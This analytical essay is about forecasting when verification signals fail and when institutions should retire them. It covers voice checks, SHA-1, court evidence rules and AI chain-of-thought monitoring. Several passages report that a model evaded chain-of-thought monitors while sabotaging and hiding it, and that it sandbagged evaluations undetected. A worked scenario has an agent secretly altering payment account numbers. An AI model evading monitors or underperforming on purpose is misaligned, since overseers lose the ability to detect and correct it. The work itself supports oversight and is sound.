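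OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's internal services while doing a genuine coding task, and to hide the sabotage. Astra sometimes evaded a monitor that read only its chain of thought (CoT). It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that OpenAI had tailored to the test and that also saw Astra's actions. Any claim about whether Astra can evade monitoring therefore has to specify the monitor.

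### Base rates from past failures

The first method assumes that a check will fail about as often as similar checks have. It needs a list of comparable checks, the date each came into use, and the date it failed, if it did. From these a forecaster can calculate a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a working check fails in a given year. The simplest version assumes that this rate never changes:

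hazard rate = number of failures ÷ total years the checks worked

chance of failure within *t* years = 1 − e^(−hazard rate × *t*)

In the earlier table of broken authentication factors, text-message codes, CAPTCHAs, voiceprints and remote face checks lasted 5, 6, 4 and 7 years before their first public failure. That is 4 failures in 22 years of use, or 0.18 a year. At that rate, a signal has a 42% chance of failing within three years.

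That estimate is too high because the list leaves out checks that still work. Suppose institutions adopted six other checks in the same period, and each has worked for ten years so far. Including them would add 60 years to the total but no failures. The number six is invented to show how much the correction can matter.

| Checks included | Failures | Years of use | Failures per year | Chance of failure within three years |
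|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four recent failures | 4 | 22 | 0.18 | 42% |
| The same four and six invented survivors | 4 | 82 | 0.05 | 14% |
| All five failures, including knowledge questions | 5 | 121 | 0.04 | 12% |

The 42% estimate is also based on only four failures, so even if the hazard model were exactly right and the list complete, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 70%.

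The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. For knowledge questions, the rate was near zero for decades and then jumped when public records went online. Counting only the years after such a change gives a better match but leaves even fewer cases.

The failures in the list also differ from the one in the company's question. In the public record, voiceprints count as broken from the day a customer's twin got in on his eighth attempt, but that is little evidence of whether 10% of fakes would pass. A base rate is most useful for noticing when a more detailed forecast has become too confident.

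### Extrapolating a measured trend

If an institution has measured the same thing several times, it can extend the trend. Percentages need some care, because they can't go above 100 and because a change from 1% to 2% usually means more than one from 50% to 51%. Forecasters often convert them to log-odds first:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are 0 at a share of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. When log-odds rise steadily, the percentage follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. New technologies often spread or improve in roughly this way.

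We can test the method on OpenAI's figures for CoT controllability, which measures how often a model follows instructions about its own reasoning. The figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Instructions followed | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | −4.06 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | −1.65 | +2.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 0.44 | +2.09 |

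A forecaster who knew only the first two figures could have added another 2.41 to −1.65 to get 0.76, or 68%. Astra scored 60.9%. Other ways of extending the trend would have been much less accurate. Adding the same number of percentage points again gives 30.5%, and multiplying by the same factor again gives an impossible 152%.

This is a back-test, meaning a forecast made after the answer was known, and it uses three data points from one developer. Any two points define a line, so the only evidence for the method is that the third landed near it. The choice of models also helped the forecast succeed. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model in the same family as Sol, had about as little control as earlier models, so someone who had followed the smaller models would have seen no trend.

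The method also assumes that models are released at equal intervals, which they aren't. If progress depends on time rather than the number of releases, and the wait for the third model had been 1.5 times as long as the wait for the second, the projection would have been 88% instead of 68%.

We can trust a trend more when we know something about its cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers, and with training on text written by other models. A model's ability to work without a CoT depends more on how well it predicts text after its initial training and on some changes to its architecture. OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as they become more intelligent, but acknowledges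 that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Those findings suggest that the rise will continue, but they also identify ways it could reverse or matter less. A developer could lower controllability by changing its training data. A new architecture might let a model do so much of its reasoning internally that its control over the written part hardly matters.

Extending the line by one more step of 2.09 gives about 93% for the model after Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to the summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this model is better than its predecessor at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. That fits the direction of the trend but doesn't confirm the 93% estimate, because evading a monitor is a different skill from obeying an instruction about capital letters. Controllability is also becoming less useful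 as a measure, because once a model follows nearly every instruction about its CoT, further increases hardly change the risk. An overseer then needs to know how often the model evades a monitor.

### What forecasters could have known in time

A more basic problem with the back-test is that forecasters would not have had the 1.7% and 16.1% figures before OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI published them that day, in the same document as the 60.9% figure. The documents it published with the two earlier models gave figures for much longer chains of thought.

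| Published with | Length of CoT | Results stated in the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 50,000 characters | GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.5%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, GPT-5.5 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | About 5,000 tokens | GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.7%, GPT-5.5 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |

In April the score was falling, and extending the trend on the log-odds scale would have given about 0.1% for the next model. OpenAI wrote that the low score increased its confidence in CoT monitoring, but the next model's score went up.

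By the middle of 2026, a forecaster had three figures for models' control over their chains of thought at about 5,000 tokens. Repeating the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol once gives 4.1% for the next model, while a line fitted to all three figures gives 1.3%. Both projections suggest that models would still have very little control over long chains of thought. But OpenAI then found that Astra could write very long chains of thought that followed complicated instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout. In another test, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated history question correctly.

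The earlier documents included charts of controllability at different lengths, so a careful forecaster might have estimated the shorter-length figures from those. But the forecaster would have had to know to look at the shorter lengths. The tests also changed slightly, since OpenAI's figures covered five sets of problems for GPT-5.6 and three for Astra.

The back-test therefore shows that log-odds suit this kind of data, but it is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted Astra's score. Tests on long chains of thought were poorly suited to early warning because nearly every model failed them. A test that models already pass some of the time provides earlier warning.

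A company can avoid the problem of changing tests by repeating its own test each quarter. Suppose 4 of 200 cloned calls (2%) pass in one quarter and 7 of 200 (3.5%) pass in the next. The log-odds of passing rise by 0.575. Reaching the 10% threshold would take a further rise of 1.12, or about two more quarters at the same rate. But three extra calls could easily be chance, so the company would need more calls per test, or several more quarters of results, before it could rely on that forecast.

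### The cost of faking

When nobody has measured a pass rate but prices are public, a tracker can record what a tool costs, how much of the target's speech or writing it needs, what computer it runs on and how much skill it takes. Faking voices has become much cheaper and easier. In 2017 the start-up Lyrebird was developing its cloning software, and by 2023 a reporter could use a free voice-cloning service to get into a bank account. In December 2025, Lyu wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that a few seconds of audio were enough for a convincing clone.

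Costs matter because they determine which attacks are worth trying:

break-even pass rate = cost of one attempt ÷ gain from a success

If an attempt costs $200 and a successful fraud brings in $50,000, the attacker makes money when more than 0.4% of attempts succeed. If the cost falls to $5, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Cheaper tools can therefore bring many more attacks against a check whose pass rate hasn't changed, which worsens the prior odds but leaves the likelihood ratio the same. Lyu reports that some large retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day.

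Buying the tool is only part of the work of an attack. The fraudsters who robbed Fideuram also had to learn how its executives wrote to each other, forge legal papers and move the money through foreign accounts. AI may reduce some of that work, but a tracker that recorded only the price of voice cloning would have missed most of it. Claims about how much speech a tool needs can also mislead, because they seldom include how often the resulting clones pass a check. In Hong and colleagues' test, clones made from 20 minutes of speech each passed a voiceprint check 43% to 83% of the time, and clones made from a few seconds might do worse.

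### How fast tools spread

The first system able to fake a signal usually belongs to a laboratory or a large company. Diffusion lag is the time between when that system appears and when cheap, widely available tools can do the same. A forecaster who knows when the first system appeared can add the lag to estimate when those tools will be able to fake the signal.

For language models, a common proxy is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 vary by a factor of about two:

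- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of general capability. The difference in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag at about three months in early December for the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, and about six months for the best American one.
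- Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives the longer lag in its title.

The lag on a general index may differ from the lag for a particular attack, as the cybersecurity figure shows. An average lag also doesn't show whether open-weight models are already good enough for an attack, and if they are, the closed models' lead makes no difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the group's work, includes a report from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

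These lags probably don't apply directly to voice and video. Attackers don't have to wait for a downloadable voice model if a company will sell them access to a better one, and the reporter who got into his Lloyds account in 2023 used an online service. For tools sold openly, the lag may be close to zero. Commercial services still have some advantage in quality, since the players in Müller and Choong's game caught fewer fakes from them than from voice generators overall. But the free programs that Hong and colleagues tested were good enough to defeat a voiceprint system.

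The history of voiceprints also shows a much longer delay. Almost six years passed between Lyrebird's warning and the first widely reported break-in with a synthetic voice. Part of that time went into improving the technology, and part may have passed before anybody tried a break-in and told the press. A forecast for voice or video should therefore estimate separately when the tools will be good enough, when criminals will be able to get them, and when criminals will use them against this kind of target. For live video, it should also track the price of a computer fast enough to keep up with a conversation.

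### Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Experts may know about tools and attacks that aren't public yet. An institution that wants to use their judgement should ask several of them the same precise question separately, request probabilities, and take the median. It should keep the answers and score them when the forecast date arrives.

The usual measure is the Brier score. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average of

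(forecast probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But if only a tenth of the events happen, answering 10% every time scores 0.09, so an expert should have to beat the score from always answering the base rate as well as the score from always answering 50%.

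Most published forecasts about verification signals can't receive a Brier score because they contain no probabilities. Lyu, for example, expected 2026 to bring video-call participants synthesised in real time and scammers who used responsive avatars instead of fixed videos. He didn't say how many there would be, how convincing they would be, or to whom. A single case would have satisfied the forecast, and free software for swapping faces on live video had existed since 2021. The forecast was a sensible warning about where the technology was going, but no result in 2026 could have counted clearly against it.

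His claim that voice cloning had already crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" is easier to check. It fits the evidence on identity fairly well, since listeners judged clones to be the same person almost as often as real recordings. But it is too strong about whether a voice sounds human, because players in a game published the following year still caught 71% of fakes.

Lyu also cites an estimate from the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth of nearly 900%. Those figures are inconsistent, because a sixteenfold rise over two years is a fourfold rise each year, or annual growth of 300%. At 900% a year, there would have been about 50 million deepfakes by 2025. A forecaster who projected two years ahead at 900% instead of 300% would overestimate the total about sixfold.

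Statements by developers have a similar weakness. In March 2026 Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI wrote that controllability was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring. That may have been correct, but it was only about risk at the time, so Astra's results six months later neither confirm nor refute it. Their promise to publish controllability scores with future models was more useful, because those scores showed the change. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, expects that OpenAI's CoT monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. He gives no date, and he grants that monitors can still catch some sabotage when they see both the CoT and the actions.

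Forecasts with dates are easier to compare with what happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported the first AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The researchers' median forecast for when AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade was 2026. Language models could plausibly do so by 2023, about three years earlier.

Before Astra's release, researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the length of task that models could complete 50% of the time without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). They measured length by how long a person would need. Their median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They later tested Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because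 Astra had nearly reached the top of their test, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds their forecast for 2028.

This miss is a reason for caution about the neat result for controllability, which rested on two points. Here the researchers had seven years of data, and one release still overtook their trend. The UK AI Security Institute's results for mathematics, given earlier, show a similar jump from Sol to Astra. Such jumps can't be predicted from a smooth curve, so a forecaster should widen the range to allow for them.

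A Brier score would not show how large the miss was. A median date gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then, so it scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens by that date. If in April the researchers had instead given a 5% chance of passing 7 minutes by the end of September, they would have scored 0.90. Institutions should therefore ask for the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates.

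Both dated forecasts were too slow, but that doesn't prove that experts usually are. If a signal is forecast to fail in 2028, we can learn by 2026 that the forecast was too slow, but we can't learn that it was too fast until 2028 has passed. Early results therefore make forecasters look too cautious. Scoring them fairly requires tracking every forecast made in a given year until all the forecast dates have passed.

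### A worked estimate

The following estimate, as of early December 2026, combines the four methods for one signal, the chain of thought (CoT) of the company's payment agent. The company plans to run the agent on an open-weight model on its own computers and wants to know how long it can rely on the CoT.

| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Signal | The agent's CoT, read by a monitor that sees nothing else and flags at most 5% of honest payments |
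| Population | Simulated supplier payments on the company's test system |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 20 hours spent writing instructions that tell the agent to change an account number and keep quiet about it, with no further training of the model |
| Fake pass rate | At least 50% of the altered payments pass the monitor |
| Date | By 31 December 2027, using the best open-weight model then available |

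The period from early December 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 1.07 years. Over that period, the hazard rates of 0.05 and 0.18 give failure chances of 5% and 18%, and their midpoint of about 12% is the starting base rate. Authentication factors are only loosely comparable to a model's reasoning, so this base rate will get little weight.

The next step uses the trend and the diffusion lag to estimate whether, by the deadline, an open-weight model will be about as good as Astra at controlling its CoT and at working without one. Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so a lag of three to seven months puts an equivalent open-weight model between December 2026 and April 2027. Even a lag of fourteen months would end before the deadline. OpenAI's findings about causes also support this forecast, since developers of open-weight models use reinforcement learning and model-generated text too. But control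 doesn't always rise with general ability. Terra had little of it, and Google found no increase between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon. The estimate for this step is 85%, with a range from 70% to 95%.

The estimate uses a 70% chance, with a range from 50% to 90%, that a model with that much control would hide half of the altered payments. Changing an account number takes almost no written reasoning, and OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a CoT monitor could make it write much less. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, monitors missed 82% of bad answers from small open models, although those models had learned the behaviour from faulty rewards and nobody had told them to hide it. However, in OpenAI's tests, Astra evaded monitors that read its CoT alone only some of the time. If no open-weight model matches Astra in time, the estimate uses a 25% chance that a weaker one would write too little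 for the monitor to catch it.

The central figure is then 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 63%. The table's last row averages each result with the base rate on the log-odds scale, giving the base rate a weight of one-tenth.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches Astra's control and its ability to work without a CoT | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| If so, at least half of altered payments pass | 50% | 70% | 90% |
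| If not, at least half pass anyway | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of failure from these assumptions | 38% | 63% | 88% |
| Base rate | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| Combined chance of failure by the end of 2027 | 32% | 57% | 83% |

The signal is thus a little more likely than not to fail by the end of 2027, with a plausible range from about 30% to 85%. The percentages in the first three rows and the weight of one-tenth are judgements informed by the evidence. Someone who thought authentication factors were a closer match might give the base rate a weight of one-third, which would lower the central estimate to about 42%.

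The only expert opinion in the estimate was OpenAI's expectation that monitoring will get harder, because nobody had published a probability for this event or a similar one. The company could ask a few specialists for their probabilities without first showing them its own estimate.

The second assumption matters most. Raising it from 50% to 90%, with the others at their central values, raises the result before averaging from 46% to 80%. Moving the first across its whole range changes the result only from 57% to 68%. The company could also learn about the second assumption this month by trying the altered-payment test on the best open-weight model available. It can do this because it would run the model itself and could read the full CoT instead of a summary. If half of the altered payments pass, the signal has already failed.

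## Deciding when to stop relying on a signal

An institution that expects a signal to fail still has to decide when to stop relying on it. Starting tomorrow, the officer who approves payments could call every director back on a known number, but the calls take time, and nearly all of them would confirm that the original caller was genuine.

### The replacement rule

Replacing a check pays when the losses it prevents exceed what it adds in cost:

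replace if *a*(*f* − *g*)*L* > *c*

Here *a* is the share of attempts that are attacks, *f* and *g* are the fake pass rates of the old and new checks, *L* is the loss from each successful attack, and *c* is the added cost per decision. The difference *f* − *g* is the extra share of attacks that the new check would stop.

Suppose a successful attack costs $1 million and 1% of attacks would get past a callback. The table gives the value of the callback per decision.

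| Share of calls that are attacks | If 5% of fakes pass now | If 60% of fakes pass now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.40 | $5.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.00 | $59.00 |

The added cost should include delays to honest people as well as staff time. If a callback takes $1 of the officer's time and delays 1 genuine payment in 200, at $200 per delay, it costs $2 per decision. With 1 attack in 100,000 calls, the company should keep the old check if 5% of fakes pass and replace it if 60% do.

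A forecast helps if the company doesn't know which of those rates it faces. Making callbacks while the voice check still works wastes $1.60 per call ($2 minus $0.40). Skipping them after the check has failed wastes $3.90 per call ($5.90 minus $2). The company should therefore switch to callbacks once the chance of failure exceeds 1.60 ÷ (1.60 + 3.90), or 29%, rather than wait until failure is more likely than not.

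The same arithmetic shows when a better forecast is worth paying for. The estimate for the payment agent's chain of thought (CoT) was a 32% to 83% chance of failure by the end of 2027. If the costs and pass rates in this example also applied to the agent, a $2 replacement would be justified by then even at the low end of that range. A $5 replacement would need an 84% chance, just above the high end. More forecasting would help only if the replacement cost between $2 and $5.

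The share of attempts that are attacks is usually the hardest number to find, but the company can calculate the break-even rate, above which an extra check is worth its cost. If 60% of fakes pass, a $2 callback pays for itself when more than about 1 call in 295,000 is an attack. A manager who cannot estimate the attack rate may still be confident that it is higher than that.

The rate will also change. Cheaper tools and a reputation for weak checks both attract more attackers. A stronger check may deter attackers altogether, a benefit the formula leaves out.

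### Losses that are hard to price

The rule uses average losses, so it can mislead a company that couldn't survive one large loss. If the company gets 10,000 calls a year and 1 in 100,000 is an attack, it faces one attack a decade on average. If 60% of fakes pass and each one that passes loses the company $1 million, the expected loss is $60,000 a year. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million should pay more than $60,000 a year to avoid the risk, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

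The rule can fail to give a useful answer when the potential loss is enormous and nobody knows the attack rate, because the result then depends on a guess at that rate. Suppose an AI agent could do $1 trillion of damage by sabotaging critical systems, and a new check would stop half of the attempts that the old one misses. The new check is worth $500 per action if 1 action in a billion is an attempt, but only 50 cents if the rate is 1 in a trillion. Ruling out the higher rate would take about 3 billion actions without an attempt, and even then a new model might behave differently.

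Much of such a loss would fall on people other than the developer, so a developer that counted only its own losses would keep a failing check for too long.

An institution can decide how often it would tolerate a catastrophe instead of putting a monetary value on one. Suppose it makes 10,000 critical decisions a year, expects 1 in 100,000 to be an attack, and will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an attack succeeds. That works out to 0.1 expected attacks a year, so its verification check can let through at most 1% of them. If it cautiously assumed one attack a year, the limit would be 0.1%. If it had no check that good, it would have to make fewer such decisions or limit the harm each one can do.

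### Starting early enough

Replacing a check takes time, so an institution has to begin before the check fails. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple test for when to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break. In terms of verification signals, it is:

act now if *x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long the evidence must stay convincing, *y* is how long the migration will take, and *z* is the time until the signal fails.

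We add the two periods because the old system stays in use until the migration ends. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for 20 years and needs 5 years to change its encryption. If it starts today, the last record encrypted under the old system must stay secret until 25 years from now. If quantum computers will be able to break that encryption 15 years from now, the hospital should have started 10 years ago, because thieves can copy encrypted records and decrypt them later.

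For a live check, *x* is close to zero, because a telephone call only has to convince the officer for a few minutes. The company then has to start migrating once the migration would take longer than the check will last. Since nobody knows exactly when the check will fail, the company should use a pessimistic date instead of the median. At the hazard rates calculated earlier from past failures, the chance of failure reaches 10% after about 7 months (at 0.18 a year) or 25 months (at 0.05 a year). If a company needs 9 months to replace its check and will accept a 10% risk that the check fails first, it is 2 months late at the higher rate and has 16 months to spare at the lower one.

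Stored recordings are harder to protect. Suppose a bank keeps recordings of telephone orders for seven years, in case a customer denies having given one. Each recording becomes weaker evidence as voices become easier to fake. If the bank needs a year to change its procedures, voices would have to stay hard to fake for eight years after it decides to change them. People already accept most voice clones of speakers they don't know, so a bank that relies on the voice alone has waited too long.

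Unlike the hospital, the bank can preserve part of what it would otherwise lose by lodging a digital fingerprint of each recording with an outside party now. The fingerprint would later prove that the file existed before the dispute, but not that the caller was genuine.

A model's stored reasoning doesn't become less informative when later models gain more control over theirs. If a company investigates in 2029 what its agent did in 2026, the chain of thought from 2026 is as informative about the old model as it ever was, provided nobody has altered the log.

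### Withdrawals planned in advance

Cryptographers have the most experience withdrawing a tool before it fails in public. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and digital signatures are secure only if nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2005, researchers showed that making two such files for SHA-1, a widely used hash function, would take much less computation than it should. The following year, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013. Researchers published the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in February 2017.

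NIST's deadline for ending SHA-1 signatures came three years before SHA-1's first public failure, but its ban on voice comparison came eight years after a mimic fooled a bank. NIST also set different rules for different uses of SHA-1. Agencies could keep checking old SHA-1 signatures after they stopped making new ones, and they have until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 from everything else.

In November 2024, NIST published a draft proposal to phase out cryptographic keys that a future quantum computer could break. The draft proposed discouraging the weaker keys after 2030 and forbidding all such keys after 2035. No quantum computer could break them at the time.

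Cryptographers can plan this far ahead because they can estimate how many steps an attack would need, and they can watch that estimate fall for years before anyone has enough computing power to carry out the attack. They also had a replacement for SHA-1 ready before the weakness appeared. Nobody can similarly calculate how much computing power it takes to fool a finance officer with a cloned voice, so an institution has to rely on repeated tests, which give less notice.

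NIST has set no end date for text-message codes, which it still allows as a restricted method. The 2017 edition of its standard required services that used them to warn users of the risk and to have a migration plan in case the method became unacceptable. Services must now also offer an alternative, partly for people who live where telephone coverage is poor. NIST may change the restricted status as threats and the telephone network change, but it has not said what losses or interception rate would lead it to do so. Restriction makes a later ban easier because the alternatives are already in place, but a service could keep using the restricted method for decades.

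### A rule written before it is needed

US federal courts are trying another approach by drafting a stricter rule without adopting it yet. Currently, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims. Testimony from someone with knowledge of the recording is usually sufficient.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) with two steps. A party that claims an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other party would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a knowledgeable witness would ordinarily no longer be enough at that point, since a convincing fake could have fooled the witness too. Courts could therefore keep relying on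 such testimony until a party presented evidence of fabrication.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of them concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file.

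The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May 2026 that an amendment was not yet warranted. According to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026), it had worked on the subject at six meetings and had drafted the text but not approved it. Furman, the committee's chair, writes that the aim is to refine the rule so that it is ready if the committee concludes that courts need it. At the next meeting, on 15 October, a panel of specialists discussed deepfakes. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's policy counsel told the committee she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. The rule was still an unapproved draft. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

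The committee waited mainly because courts had seen so few cases. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. Yet a majority in the survey favoured a rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

A count of challenges is a poor trigger because, like a bank's count of known voice fraud, it includes only the fakes that somebody suspected. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a person was indicted based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant gave the government. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. The committee heard of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

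Having the text ready also saves less time than it seems to. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that a companion rule on AI-generated evidence was more than three years from taking effect, although the committee had already published a version for comment. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino, who proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic, estimates that new tools are three to five years away. In Mosca's terms, *y* is at least three years for the courts. If the committee waits for clear evidence of harm, courts will apply the old standard for several years after that evidence arrives.

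| Signal | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 signatures | A final date and a replacement | Whether the date would slip, as it did |
| Text-message codes | Conditions of use, including an alternative | When their use must end, and on what evidence |
| Recordings in federal court | The draft of a stricter test | Whether and when to adopt it |
| OpenAI models' CoT | That a limit exists | The limit, the test and the consequence |

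### A trigger for chain-of-thought monitoring

The last row refers to the safety overview that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. In it, OpenAI said it would not accept monitorability falling "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models are aligned. Few institutions have publicly committed to a limit for any signal. But an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had broken this commitment, because OpenAI gave no number and named no test.

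OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, is more specific. It describes a Critical level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level brings obligations, even for use inside the company. When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach it, the company tightened its security and paused any work with the model that didn't yet comply. It also began requiring alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. A monitorability limit could work the same way.

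A retirement trigger is a measurement or event, fixed in advance, at which an institution stops relying on a signal. It would need at least these elements. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | The model's CoT and actions, read by a named monitor |
| Test | A fixed set of 1,000 sabotage attempts and 10,000 honest tasks, at the reasoning settings customers use |
| Threshold | The monitor misses more than 10% of the sabotage while flagging at most 1% of the honest tasks |
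| Tester | An outside institute that can read the raw CoT |
| Consequence | Within seven days, the model loses permission to change critical systems without a person's approval |
| Way back | The same institute finds that another method catches the sabotage the monitor missed |

Without a fixed test, a developer could meet the threshold by changing the questions. For instance, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of releasing Astra, and it warns that safety scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable. Tests do need to improve, but when one changes, the tester can also run the older model on the new version, as OpenAI did with Astra, so that the threshold still means the same thing.

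The conditions for relaxing a threshold need as much care as the threshold itself. OpenAI's commitment allows monitorability to fall further if the company finds new ways to show alignment. If OpenAI alone decides whether a new method is good enough, the threshold may never constrain the company.

A model might also distort the test by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could do this in an evaluation without its monitors noticing. A model that did this without being told to could look worse at evading monitors than it was. A score below the threshold is therefore weaker evidence that monitoring works than a score above it is evidence that monitoring has failed.

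Enforcement is the weakest part of the present arrangement, since OpenAI sets the limit, runs most of the tests and decides on the release. Its staff can stop individual workloads, but the commitment gives nobody outside the company a comparable power. Outside testers can publish a bad result if the developer gives them enough access to get one. A regulator could go further and make the consequence compulsory.

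Customers don't have to wait for either. The company that uses a payment agent controls the agent's permissions, so it can set its own trigger and enforce it by withdrawing the agent's permission to pay new accounts. It should give that authority to a named person who isn't responsible for how quickly payments go out.

Such a company also has to allow for chance in its tests. Suppose it can tolerate up to 10% of fakes passing and tests 200 fakes each quarter. If it acted only when 20 or more passed, it would miss a true pass rate of 10% nearly half the time. If it acted when 12 or more passed, it would detect that rate about 98% of the time. If the true rate were only 3%, it would act by mistake in about 2% of quarterly tests.

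### The costs of stopping too early

Dropping a signal early also harms people, often those the institution seldom hears from. A bank that replaces telephone checks with an app may shut out customers who have no smartphone or can't use one. Staff who work far from the office may be unable to approve anything if the company requires them to do it in person. These harms belong in *c*, but a company that measures only staff time will leave them out.

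Honest people may also face accusations. A university that stops trusting essays may turn to AI detectors, which make the errors described earlier, and treat a flag as proof. Losing confidence in a signal is a reason to ask everyone for better evidence, but it isn't evidence against any particular person. The draft court rule is consistent with this because it requires a challenger to produce specific evidence.

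A signal that is becoming unreliable may still be partly useful. In the example at the start, a failed voice check was still strong evidence of a fake after a pass had become almost no evidence that the voice was real. The officer should no longer treat a voice that sounds right as a reason to release money, but should still hold a payment when the voice sounds wrong. A chain of thought that mentions sabotage is likewise still a good reason to stop an agent.

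The company can therefore stop relying on voice approval in stages. If 60% of fakes pass, 1 call in 100,000 is an attack and a callback costs $2, then under the replacement rule a callback is worthwhile for payments above about $339,000. The company could keep accepting voice approval for payments below that limit and lower the limit as fakes improve. It would have to watch for fraudsters who split a large theft into many small ones.

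The most widespread harm is that people disbelieve genuine evidence. If people think any recording could be fake, someone caught on tape can claim the recording is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Furman's report argues that judges can already limit this, and cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court overturned a verdict after the defence lawyer claimed without basis that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

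Those powers apply only in court. An institution that retires a signal can do less damage by announcing exactly what it has stopped accepting. A director who wants to deny a genuine call could use "Voices can no longer be trusted" as an excuse, but would get little help from "We no longer release large payments on the strength of a voice."

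## Replacing failing signals without sharing their weakness

A replacement signal should support the claim that the old one no longer supports. At Fideuram, the chairman might have stopped the fraud by calling the parent company's chief executive on a number he already had. Calling the chairman back would not have helped, because the fraudsters had deceived the real chairman.

### Identity and humanness

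Five substitutes can support claims about who is at the other end. One is signed provenance, a digitally signed record that a camera or editing program attaches to a photograph or recording to show where it came from. Another is a personhood credential, a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

| Substitute | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
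|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Someone or something with access to the key answered the request | Who that was, and what they meant to approve | Malware, or an owner whom a fraudster has deceived |
| Call-back on a known number | Whoever controls that line confirmed the request | Whether that person believes a false story | A redirected line or a false directory entry |
| Two-person approval | Two account holders agreed | Whether the second made separate enquiries | Both rely on the same false story |
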